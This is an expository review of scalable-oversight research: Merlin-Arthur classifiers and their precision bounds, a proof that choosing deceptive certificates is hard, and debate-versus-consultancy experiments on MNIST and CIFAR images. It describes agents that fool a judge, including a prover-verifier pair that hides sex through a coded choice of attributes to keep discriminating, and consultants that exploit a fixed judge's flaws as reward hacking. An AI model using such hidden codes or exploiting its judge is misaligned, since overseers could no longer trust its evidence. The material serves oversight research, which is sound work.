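Measuring precision directly is rarely possible, because a patch large enough to identify a class seldom appears twice in a dataset. High completeness and soundness do not always imply high precision, and Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with 14 images. Class A has six images with a different fish in each, and one image with six different fruits. Class B has six images with one of those fruits in each, and one image with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. This strategy fails only on the two images with six objects, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7. But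 each fish or fruit appears in one image of each class, so its precision is 0.5. With 100 kinds of fish and 100 kinds of fruit, completeness and soundness would both exceed 99%, and precision would still be 0.5.

Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, measures how far a dataset allows this. Among the images that contain at least one fish, one particular fish appears in all of those in class B but only 1/6 of those in class A, so the ratio is 6. To get κ, one takes the largest such ratio among the features in each image, averages these ratios over the images of a class that contain any feature from a given set, and then chooses the set and the class that make this average largest. For the 14 images, κ is 6.

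The theorem also depends on Morgana's relative success rate, α. Among inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully for some class, α compares how often Morgana convinces Arthur of that class when it is false with how often Merlin does so when it is true. If Morgana is as successful as Merlin, α is 1.

Let c be the completeness error and s the soundness error, each measured on the class where it is worse, and let B be the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. With r = κ/α, Wäldchen and colleagues proved that

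P ≥ 1 − c − rs / (1 − c + rs/B)

The table shows what this guarantees when both errors are 1% and the classes are equally common.

| κ/α | Guaranteed average precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 100 | 0.49 | none |

For the fish and fruit, the bound gives 0.36, and the true value is 0.5.

Wäldchen and colleagues also proved that κ is never larger than the number of possible features in one input. That limit is often too loose to help. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels and so at most 784 square patches of a given size. If κ were that large and the completeness error were 1%, we could guarantee a precision of 0.9 only if Morgana fooled Arthur on no more than about one in 8,000 images. If any set of pixels can be a feature, the limit is 2 to the power 784.

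The other unknown, α, can also be very unfavorable. In one constructed dataset, Merlin proves that an image belongs to one of the classes by showing a few pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Images of the other class contain the same pixels among many others, and finding them requires solving the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Arthur classifies every image correctly from Merlin's pixels even though those pixels carry no information about the class, and a realistic Morgana would not find them in the other class's images.

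### Tests on digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the lower bound on precision on pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, where small groups of pixels recur often enough to measure precision. One of Merlin's selections from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them 2s. They assumed κ and α were small constants, and the resulting bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for larger selections but much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits when it saw few pixels. They take the agreement as support for the assumption, but they tested only four digits.

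Another version of the experiment used the digits 1 to 5 and no Morgana. As the selections shrank, the pixels themselves became less informative but Arthur's error rate stayed low, which means Merlin was conveying the class through its choice of pixels. When Morgana took part and the soundness error was below 5%, Merlin stopped conveying the class this way, and Arthur made more mistakes on small selections.

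The census experiment tested deliberate concealment. The classifier had to accept men and reject women, as a discriminating employer might. Merlin could show only one attribute of each person and incurred a penalty if that attribute was sex. When training ignored soundness, a penalty of 3.5 was enough to make Merlin hide sex. Merlin instead showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur used this code to keep discriminating. When training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed sex despite the same penalty. A penalty of 10 made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination had stopped.

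Explanations computed after the fact offered no such protection. For each of six popular explanation methods, Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same task, penalising them if the method gave weight to sex. The classifiers were about 98% accurate, compared with 75% for one that had no access to sex, yet none of the methods strongly highlighted sex.

The main experiment excluded marital status and relationship from the records. With these attributes restored and a penalty of 10, Merlin mostly showed the relationship attribute, and completeness was 71%. This is consistent with the theorem, because values such as "husband" do indicate sex. The theorem guarantees that the evidence is informative, but someone still has to decide whether using it is acceptable.

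### A debate that succeeds with uninformative evidence

Morgana can break a code because Arthur sometimes sees Morgana's feature alone. In a debate, the judge always sees evidence from both sides, and Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a dataset where the guarantee fails for this reason. The version of this dataset below has six inputs, each a pair of numbers, and an agent can reveal either number.

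| Input | Class | Merlin reveals |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | A | 1 |
| (3, 2) | B | 2 |
| (3, 4) | A | 3 |
| (5, 4) | B | 4 |
| (5, 6) | A | 5 |
| (1, 6) | B | 6 |

If a line joins every two inputs that share a number, the lines form a ring in which the classes alternate. Every line joins an input of class A to one of class B, which makes the graph bipartite. Each number therefore occurs once in each class, so it has a precision of 0.5 and carries no information about the class.

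Merlin and Arthur can still classify every input correctly. Merlin reveals the odd number for class A and the even number for class B. If Arthur sees only one distinct number, it answers A for odd and B for even. If it sees two, it looks up the only input that contains both.

Suppose the input is (3, 4), which belongs to class A. Merlin reveals 3. If Morgana also reveals 3, or reveals nothing, Arthur sees one odd number and answers A. If Morgana reveals 4, Arthur identifies the input as (3, 4) and again answers A. Morgana has no other move, and the same reasoning works for all six inputs.

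The code stops working if Arthur has to judge each number separately. Morgana can then reveal only the 4 from (3, 4), and Arthur answers B. Every input has a number that misleads Arthur in this way. Arthur's best strategy is to accept some numbers and decline on others, which achieves a completeness and soundness of 2/3 each. Unlike the debate's perfect accuracy, these low scores correctly indicate that the evidence is weak.

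When debate is used as a form of explanation, a correct verdict therefore does not show that the evidence supports it. If both agents revealed 3, a reader who did not know the code would learn nothing about the class from the transcript. A transcript with 3 and 4 would identify the input, but Morgana has no reason to reveal the 4. Swapping the order of the agents would not expose the problem, because Arthur's rule ignores order.

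The example applies to protocol-trained judges, because the judge must be able to learn a code together with the helpful agent. A fixed judge that saw the number 3 would give each class a probability of 0.5. Wäldchen and colleagues don't show that trained debaters would find such a code. They conclude that a comparable guarantee for debate would need restrictions on the judge's strategy or on the data. Testing the judge on the hostile agent's evidence alone would be one such restriction.

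### How hard it is to find a deceptive code

Nobody knows how to estimate κ for realistic images. Wäldchen and colleagues conjectured that this might matter less than it seems, because Merlin and Arthur would also find it hard to exploit a large κ. Wäldchen (2023) proved in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* that exploiting it is hard in the worst case. A certificate here is any evidence Merlin can send. A deceptive Merlin and Arthur try to use certificates with the lowest possible precision while keeping completeness and soundness above required levels.

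The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. Given a network of points joined by lines, choose k points with as many lines as possible between them. Wäldchen converts the network into a classification problem:

- Each point becomes an input outside the class.
- Each line becomes two inputs inside the class, together with two certificates that both of those inputs contain.
- The honest certificate occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 1.
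- The deceptive certificate also occurs in the two outside inputs that represent the ends of the line, so its precision is 1/2.

Completeness requires Arthur to accept every certificate Merlin uses, and soundness allows Morgana to fool Arthur on at most k outside inputs. To use as many deceptive certificates as possible, Merlin has to find the k points with the most lines between them.

So no efficient algorithm can always find the most deceptive strategy unless P equals NP. If a further conjecture about finding dense parts of networks is true, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a strategy within a factor much smaller than m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where m is the number of certificates. This factor grows slowly with m and is about 10 for 100 million certificates.

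Wäldchen cautions that deception might still be easy on typical data despite this result, since neural networks learn to classify even though classification is NP-hard in the worst case. The greatest possible deception can also exceed what the measured error rates suggest by a factor of around m, so a pair that falls well short of the maximum could still deceive a great deal. However, Wäldchen adds that a code learned in training must also work on new inputs, which is a further obstacle for the deceptive pair.

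### Concepts instead of pixels

Most later work has tried to make the method practical. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2025) replaces pixels with concepts. For photographs, the pretrained network CLIP scores how well an image matches each phrase in a fixed vocabulary, and the agents select 32 of these scores to show Arthur. The table compares this version with the pixel version and with the accuracy of an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50, on three collections of photographs.

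| Dataset | Pixels: completeness / soundness | Concepts: completeness / soundness | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15% / 96% | 83% / 99.99% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 35% / 99.7% | 67% / 99.9% | 76% |
| COCOLogic | 43% / 98% | 75% / 98% | 66% |

The pixel version's high soundness means little by itself, because an Arthur that always declines has 100% soundness. In the concept version, Arthur is hard to fool and also usually right.

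The theoretical guarantee is weaker in practice. Turan and colleagues did not estimate κ or α, and they describe the theory as a "theoretical lens" rather than a certification of each dataset. They also could not check precision directly, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same CLIP scores. The evidence is harder to verify too, since a person can confirm that a cell belongs to an image, but a concept score is computed by another network from the whole image. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that the system inherits some of CLIP's biases.

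Another experiment tested whether the game prevents shortcuts, using computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant property, such as a cube's colour, was correlated with the class during training. On a dataset with three classes, accuracy was 99.4% on scenes with the shortcut and 94.2% on scenes without it. Adding just 105 training scenes without the shortcut raised accuracy on such scenes to 97.1%. Morgana cannot expose a shortcut that holds throughout the training data, because the feature does predict the class in that data.

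*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) applies a similar three-player game to a solver's answers. A faithful translator writes a convincing proof of the solver's answer, a "sneaky" translator writes a convincing proof of a wrong one, and a verifier tries to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper proves that the players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator's proofs match the solver and the verifier achieves completeness and soundness. Training may never reach that equilibrium. The bound of Wäldchen and colleagues applies to whatever agents training has produced, whether or not they are in equilibrium, but only if κ and α are known.

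Measured soundness also depends on the Morgana used. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory requires soundness against every prover and assumes a verifier that performs each check exactly. An exhaustive search can come close to this standard for records with 14 attributes, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. For images, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor should attack a company's classifier with the auditor's own Morgana, which must be at least as capable as the company's Merlin.

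## Image experiments with a fixed judge

Arthur trains against a hostile agent and can learn to discount some kinds of evidence, which a fixed judge cannot do. Irving and colleagues, who ran the first debate experiment on MNIST in 2018, deliberately kept the judge fixed because training it together with the agents requires the true labels, and debate is meant to work without them.

### Pixels from handwritten digits

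Irving and colleagues trained one judge on six random pixels per image and another on four. The pixels always contained some ink, and each judge received their positions and brightness. Given random pixels from new images, the first judge classified 59.4% of the digits correctly and the second 48.2%.

In a debate, both agents saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then compared its scores for the two digits and ignored the other eight. In an example from the announcement by Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar traces the curve at the bottom to suggest a 6. The honest agent answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge picks 5.

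The agents needed no training. They chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations of a game and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. Before each move, an agent sampled 10,000 continuations, called rollouts, used the judge to evaluate the positions they reached, and played the pixel it had explored most often. Because the search used the real judge and the real test image, the agents were close to ideal debaters and avoided the errors a trained network would make on unfamiliar images.

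To model precommitment, the experimenters played a separate debate for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. Taking the best of nine noisy results would exaggerate the liar's ability, so they averaged three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest agent's win rate falls by only about one percentage point. In a second version, the liar named no digit in advance and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong. The table shows how often the honest agent won.

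| Pixels | First to move | With precommitment | Without precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest agent | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 4 | average | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | honest agent | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | average | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the best-known results, which are averages with precommitment, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

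In both versions, the true digit has to outscore nine others, and the only difference is when the liar chooses among them. If the liar has committed to a 6, the honest agent can use all its pixels to show that the image is not a 6. If the liar can wait, the honest agent's two or three pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits. In that version, with four pixels in total, an honest agent that moves first wins 51.0% of the time, hardly more than the judge's accuracy on random pixels. Irving and colleagues connect this to the theory of short debates, in which stating a claim in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has to cover.

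The gains with precommitment also look larger than they are, because the judge chose among ten digits on random pixels but between only two in each debate. The judge's 59.4% on random pixels is therefore not the score it would get with two digits to compare, although the honest agent's task was still not easy, since it had to win against all nine lies. Without precommitment, the judge considered all ten digits in both conditions, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four.

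Moving second is never a disadvantage. The judge looks only at the final set of pixels, so an agent with a winning plan for moving first can also win moving second by playing each planned pixel one turn late. Kovařík and Carey found the same last-mover advantage in feature debate. In these experiments, moving second gave the honest agent an advantage of 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 with six when the liar did not have to commit. Precommitment reduced the advantage to about three points in both cases.

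When the judge saw random pixels, its errors followed no obvious pattern. In debates with precommitment, however, successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because their rules let agents reveal only pixels with ink. The honest agent therefore could not show the best proof that a digit is not an 8, which is a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, like cell b in the example of the 3 and the 8.

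The announcement explains the overall result by saying that images are more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a falsehood. If so, six pixels chosen half honestly and half maliciously should be more informative than six random ones. This explanation gives the opponent no useful role, because it only spoils part of the evidence that the honest agent improves.

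The experiment could not test whether the opponent is useful, because it compared debate only with random pixels, not with consultancy. The announcement describes the experiments as "quite preliminary".

### Adding a consultant

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* made this comparison in August 2026. The study divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. Each set of four revealed cells is called a mask, and each image has 58,905 possible masks. The judge is again a small neural network trained on random masks.

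The images come from MNIST, FashionMNIST (ten types of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The study also uses a "whitened" version of each dataset, in which every class has the same average image and the pixels within each class are uncorrelated and equally variable. This removes the simplest differences between the classes. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels then does no better than chance, so classifiers have to use more complicated patterns. Because the whitening differs by class, it requires the labels, even for test images. It may also leave new traces of the class, which would explain why a classifier that sees whole images does better on whitened FashionMNIST than on the original.

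| Images | Classifier that sees everything | Judge with ideal cells | Judge with random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 99.7% | 58.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 96.8% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 70.9% | 70.2% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 69.6% | 67.4% | 31.0% |

For the middle column, a selector takes the answer of the classifier that sees the whole image and shows the judge the mask that best supports that answer. The judge then becomes almost as accurate as that classifier. The study concludes that four cells are enough in principle, and that the gap between the last two columns is how much a protocol could improve.

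These figures also show that the judge is easy to persuade. The selector argues for the classifier's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it is for 29% of the CIFAR10 photographs, and the judge seems to accept most of these wrong answers too. A selector can find support for many claims because it has 58,905 masks to choose from.

This study computes the judge's verdict on every mask of all 10,000 test images in advance and works out perfect play from the results, so its agents don't have to sample possible continuations as the 2018 agents did. The agents are not told the true class, so selection accuracy is meaningful for both protocols.

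A full-strength consultant claims the class with the most convincing mask and shows the judge that mask. The judge always agrees, so selection accuracy equals judge accuracy.

In a debate, the first agent names a class, and the opponent tries to minimize the judge's probability for that class without naming one of its own. The study tries other rules only with trained judges. In the two-turn version, the first agent reveals two cells and the opponent replies with two. In the four-turn version, they take turns revealing one cell at a time. The first agent names the class that would end with the highest probability if both sides played perfectly.

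In consultancy, a false class wins if even one mask supports it more convincingly than any mask supports the truth. In a two-turn debate, the first agent can open with any of 630 pairs of cells, and the opponent has 561 possible replies to each. A false class wins only if some opening pair, after the most damaging reply, still supports it better than any opening pair supports the truth after the most damaging reply.

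This requirement makes a large difference. At full strength, the first agent in a debate claims the true class more often than the consultant does on all six sets of images. The gap ranges from 4.8 points on MNIST to 22.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, where the consultant names the wrong class for about half of the images. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* recommends checking for such failures before comparing protocols, because an opponent has little to correct if honest claims already earn a consultant the highest payoff.

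*My personal research agenda version 1* reports a similar result for MNIST, about 95% for debate and about 90% for consultancy.

### Agents that choose less than the best option

The ranking could be different for agents below full strength, so the study varies their strength using quantilizers, an idea from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from, say, the 10% that best serve its goal. It doesn't simply take the top action, which may score well only because the goal omits something important.

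Choosing only from the top 10% of actions makes any action at most ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on the trusted distribution and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

In the image study, the trusted distribution is a random choice of cells, the kind of evidence the judge learned from. For each class, a quantilized consultant ranks all masks by how well they support that class and keeps the best few. It then claims the class whose best masks support it most on average, and shows one of those masks at random.

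The image of the 3 that can be mistaken for an 8 illustrates the difference this makes. It has six possible pairs of cells, and the table shows the results of applying the same procedure to the probabilities given earlier.

| Consultant picks from | Average for 8 | Average for 3 | Claim | Chance that the judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 6 pairs | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3 | 50% |
| best 5 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 3 | 60% |
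| best 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3 | 75% |
| best 3 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 3 | 100% |
| best 2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 3 | 100% |
| best 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 8 | 0% |

The false claim has one excellent pair, a and c, while the true claim, 3, has three good ones. A consultant that must pick at random between its two best pairs can't rely on getting a and c, so it does better by claiming 3.

For debates, the study applies the same idea to every move. Each agent ranks its possible moves by their average outcome and plays one of the best few at random. Only the cells are chosen this way, because an agent that picked its class at random from the ten would usually be wrong.

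These agents are an imperfect model of weak debaters. They play carelessly, but their strategies account for the exact probability of every careless move in the rest of the game. According to the study, this makes them less like people as the number of turns grows.

### Debate compared with an average of random masks

At the weakest setting, all cells are random, and consultancy and debate become the same procedure. The agent claims the class with the highest average probability in the judge's verdicts over all 58,905 masks. It selects no evidence, so one could calculate the average directly, without agents. The table shows selection accuracy, with four-turn debates in the last two columns.

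| Images | Average over all masks | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength | Debate, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.53% | 90.44% | 95.30% | 95.43% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.73% | 71.95% | 93.32% | 95.65% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.41% | 72.59% | 79.61% | 80.06% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.50% | 50.62% | 73.56% | 75.37% |
| CIFAR10 | 49.09% | 40.86% | 47.83% | 49.40% |
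| CIFAR10, whitened | 44.35% | 31.53% | 40.33% | 44.92% |

As the consultant gets stronger, it names the true class less often. The total drop ranges from 3.1 points on MNIST to 22.8 on whitened MNIST, and the consultant does not beat the average by more than 0.17 points at any strength. In the example with the 3, the claim changes abruptly at full strength. For other images it changes at other strengths, so accuracy over a whole dataset falls gradually.

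Debate stays much closer to the average. At full strength it ends between 4.0 points below it and 1.8 points above it.

Debate's lead of up to 22.9 points over the strongest consultant therefore comes mostly from the consultant's decline. Even at its best strength, debate beats the simple average by only 2.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 points on MNIST and less than one point on the other four sets. These margins may be slightly too high, because the study picked the best strength on the same test images it used for scoring. With 10,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a point, although testing both methods on the same images with the same judge reduces the uncertainty in the comparison.

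The average does so well because it uses the whole image. Each mask reveals only four cells, but together the masks cover all 36, and many of the judge's errors cancel out. A few hundred masks give nearly the full benefit. In another part of the study, a judge trained on random masks of CIFAR10 images was right 37.4% of the time with one mask, 45.8% with the average of 144 masks and 46.1% with the average of all masks. Running this judge a few hundred times per image can provide most of the benefit of debate without any agents.

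*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* concludes that debate acts here mainly as a "regularizer", a constraint that prevents over-optimisation. The opponent keeps the first agent away from the rare masks that fool the judge, but it doesn't help the judge extract more from the evidence. If debate worked as the complexity argument suggests, it should have come closer to the classifier that sees everything, but on whitened FashionMNIST it stays near 75% even at its best strength, while that classifier reaches 97.0%. The study finds further support in its experiments with trained judges. These judges are harder to exploit, and debate had no clear lead over consultancy with them.

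The other effect was very unlikely to appear with the fixed judge, because this judge treats every mask as a random sample, unlike the judge in the complexity argument. Its input doesn't show which agent revealed each cell or which class the first agent claimed. The result therefore doesn't count against the theory, but a win for debate over consultancy with a fixed judge is only weak evidence for it.

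Preventing exploitation may still be valuable in itself, especially where no easily computed average is available. Random cells of an image usually point to the right class, but this isn't true of all evidence. In the study's example of a question about a book, a few random lines will rarely contain the answer, and averaging the guesses of many people who each read different lines might reliably produce a wrong answer.

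A designer could instead limit the consultant's strength, but finding the right limit requires labels, as it did in these experiments. A protocol whose accuracy hardly changes with the agents' strength avoids this problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something prevents it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report the same pattern for language models. A single agent learned to fool a weaker, fixed judge, while debate kept the judge's performance stable as long as the critic had to keep its arguments short.

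### Why the judge's own accuracy behaves differently

As the consultant becomes stronger, its claims become less accurate, but the judge's decisions improve at first. In the table for the 3, the judge is right half the time when the cells are random, always right when the consultant picks from its best two or three pairs, and wrong when the consultant picks the single best. A moderately strong consultant still claims the truth and supports it with better evidence than random cells would provide. Beyond some point, the consultant can find better evidence for a false claim.

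In the study, judge accuracy rose and then fell on five of the six image sets, peaking between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength. On the sixth, MNIST, it kept rising to the end.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attribute such curves to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who has most overestimated the item. Similarly, the option that an imperfect judge scores highest is often one whose score is too high, and the more options an agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one of these. They studied methods such as generating n answers and keeping the one that scores best. For a broad class of these methods, they proved that average true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so if it rises and then falls, it can't rise again.

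The theorem from Khalaf and colleagues assumes that every option remains possible at every strength. A quantilizer excludes every option below its cut-off, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the image study, though the winner's curse still does. Selection accuracy declines almost from the start, and judge accuracy usually rises and then falls, which matches two of the patterns Khalaf and colleagues describe.

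The next table shows judge accuracy, again with four-turn debates. The agents debate at full strength, the level at which the judge is most accurate when both agents are equally strong.

| Images | One random mask | Consultancy, best strength | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 79.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
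| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 76.7% | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 63.2% | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 39.3% | 44.4% | 40.9% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 31.0% | 35.9% | 31.5% | 33.3% |

Debate gives a more accurate judge than consultancy with the strongest consultant on every set except MNIST. If the consultant's strength is instead chosen to make the judge most accurate, consultancy is ahead on four of the six sets, and debate leads on the two FashionMNIST sets by about a point at most. Someone who wanted the judge to make the final decision and somehow knew how strong to make the consultant would have little reason to prefer debate.

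Under debate, the first agent also claims the true class much more often than the judge chooses it, for 93.3% of whitened MNIST images compared with 75.8%. Suppose the opponent can reduce the judge's probability for the true class to 0.35 and for any false class to 0.10. The first agent claims the true class, because 0.35 is the highest probability it can guarantee. But the cells revealed to the judge may give another class a probability of 0.40, and the judge will choose that class because it can't see the claim.

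Half of the cells in a debate come from an agent that tries to lower the judge's confidence in what is usually the true class, which is a considerable handicap when there are only four cells. The study acknowledges that the comparison with consultancy may therefore be unfair, but argues that a good protocol should do better with the same amount of information. It suggests a future experiment in which the first agent reveals three cells and the opponent one.

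The two measures also conflict when the agents are unequal in strength. In two-turn debates, a stronger opponent makes the first agent's claim slightly more accurate on all six sets of images but makes the judge less accurate, while a stronger first agent makes the judge more accurate. The judge is most accurate when a nearly full-strength first agent faces a much weaker opponent, which is close to consultancy.

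## Image experiments with a judge trained for the protocol

Researchers disagree about whether a debate experiment should train its judge. Irving and colleagues called training the judge together with the agents "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it requires the true labels. The 2026 study that compared debate with consultancy on images cut into 36 cells took the opposite view and trained judges in half of its experiments. It argues that the complexity results describe a judge whose only weakness is a lack of computing power. A judge trained on random cells has a second weakness, because it treats selected cells as if they were random. If debate helps this judge, the opponent may only be correcting that mistake. The theorem also allows the judge to be chosen to suit the problem, and training is the closest an experimenter can come to that.

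The objection about labels is weaker when training and testing use different images. The judge learns from labelled training images and is scored on test images whose labels it never receives. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters, using a game in which a verifier tries to answer correctly while a prover argues for "yes" whatever the truth is. If the verifier can choose its rule after seeing the case, it can pick one that always gives the right answer for that case, and it learns nothing about checking the prover. If the verifier must fix its rule before the case appears, and the prover then responds to the rule, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the rule is complete and sound.

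Kenton and colleagues, who kept the judge fixed in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, object that anyone with labels for a task would use them directly instead of relying on a judge. The image study acknowledges that its trained judges are unrealistic, since real oversight depends on people, who can learn to judge only to a limited extent.

One compromise is to train the judge on labelled data and then use it on unlabelled data. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, assume that the verifier learns from labelled examples how to question the prover and must then generalise. In 2023, Anthropic trained a judge alongside debaters on reading questions with known answers, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the gain came from better use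 of the arguments. As a next step, Anthropic proposed freezing such a judge and training new debaters on an unfamiliar task.

The image study takes its training and test images from the same datasets, so it can show whether an opponent helps a well-prepared judge, but not how to prepare a judge for questions nobody can label.

### The training loop

At each training step, the agents search for their best play against the current judge. The judge then receives the resulting cells and adjusts its parameters slightly to give the true class a higher probability. The agents are search procedures with no parameters of their own, so training can't cycle between two learners that keep adapting to each other. The study reports no instability.

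Each adjustment to the judge treats the agents' play as fixed. The study's justification is that the agents choose from a finite list, so a tiny change in the judge usually leaves their choice the same. Sometimes, however, a tiny change makes an agent switch from a true claim to a false one, and the judge's error jumps. The adjustments don't account for these jumps, so the trained judges may be worse than the best judges their networks could represent.

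Every protocol gets 1,296 judge evaluations per image:

- A consultant compares 1,296 random masks.
- In a two-turn debate, the first agent considers 36 pairs of cells, and the opponent considers 36 replies to each.
- In a four-turn debate, the agents consider six cells at each turn, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences.

The searches use equal computation, but the consultant has more options to choose from. It shows the best of 1,296 masks, while the first agent in a two-turn debate shows the best of 36 pairs. The searches cover only 2.2% of the possible masks in consultancy, 0.4% of the possible plays in a two-turn debate and 0.1% of the possible sequences in a four-turn debate. The full-strength agents that faced the fixed judge searched every possibility, so a higher score with a trained judge may partly reflect a weaker agent.

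A debate judge receives the cells in separate input channels that show which agent revealed them. To measure whether this information matters, the study pairs each debate judge with a shuffled control, a judge that receives the four selected cells in random order. Three scoring rules and two debate lengths give six debate judges, each with its own control. With one consultancy judge, this makes 13 judges per dataset.

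### Three scoring rules

Under all three rules, the first agent names a class, a, and tries to get a high final score for it from the judge. The rules differ in whether and when the second agent names a class of its own, b.

| Rule | When the second agent names a class | What the first agent maximises and the second minimises |
|---|---|---|
| attack only | never | score of a |
| early naming | in reply to the first agent's class | score of a minus score of b |
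| late naming | after all the cells are visible | score of a minus score of b |

Under the attack-only rule, the second agent risks nothing by criticizing, because it never has to defend an alternative. According to the study, this can leave the judge with too little confidence in correct claims. Early naming makes the critic defend a class, but if both agents name the same one, their scores are identical and the payoff is zero whichever cells they show. Neither agent then has any reason to show informative cells.

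The ambiguous 3 from the beginning, where each agent reveals one of four cells, shows how this happens. The first agent claims 3.

- **Attack only:** The debate goes as before, with b and c shown and 3 at 0.75.
- **Early naming:** If the opponent names 8, it loses by 0.75 to 0.25. If it names 3 as well, the result is a draw, so it names 3. The agents might now show any pair, including a and c, which makes the judge answer 8 with a probability of 0.90. With random cells the judge is wrong half the time, even though both agents have named the right class.
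- **Late naming:** The opponent will name whichever class the cells favour. If the first agent opened with a, the opponent could reply with c, name 8 and win by 0.90 to 0.10. The first agent therefore opens with b, after which every pair favours 3.

The study recommends late naming rather than forbidding the agents from giving the same answer. Such a ban is easy to enforce with ten digits, but according to the study, there is no reliable way to decide whether two answers to an open question differ.

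### Judges that see only the cells

Some of the trained judges, like the fixed judge, do not receive the first agent's claim. On MNIST, the judge's accuracy under consultancy was 95.8%. The next table shows the results for debate.

| Rule | Turns | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy, shuffled control | Selection accuracy | Selection accuracy, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack only | 2 | 92.3% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
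| attack only | 4 | 85.2% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| early naming | 2 | 58.4% | 57.9% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| early naming | 4 | 58.6% | 57.8% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| late naming | 2 | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 92.1% |
| late naming | 4 | 81.4% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 86.4% |

The best debate result is 3.5 points below consultancy. With the fixed judge and full-strength agents, debate's selection accuracy on the same digits had been 4.8 points higher than consultancy's.

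Early naming fails, as in the example: the judge's accuracy is about 58%, slightly below the 60.6% that the fixed judge achieved with random cells. Yet the first agent's claims are more accurate than under either of the other rules. The study suggests that the agent has to name a digit that would win with many different selections of cells. Choosing a digit this way is close to averaging the judge's verdicts over random masks, which achieved 93.5% with the fixed judge, close to the two-turn result of 93.8%.

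The ranking of the rules therefore depends on the measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for evaluating these protocols for alignment. Someone who wanted only the first agent's answers might choose early naming, even though its transcripts would be nearly worthless as evidence.

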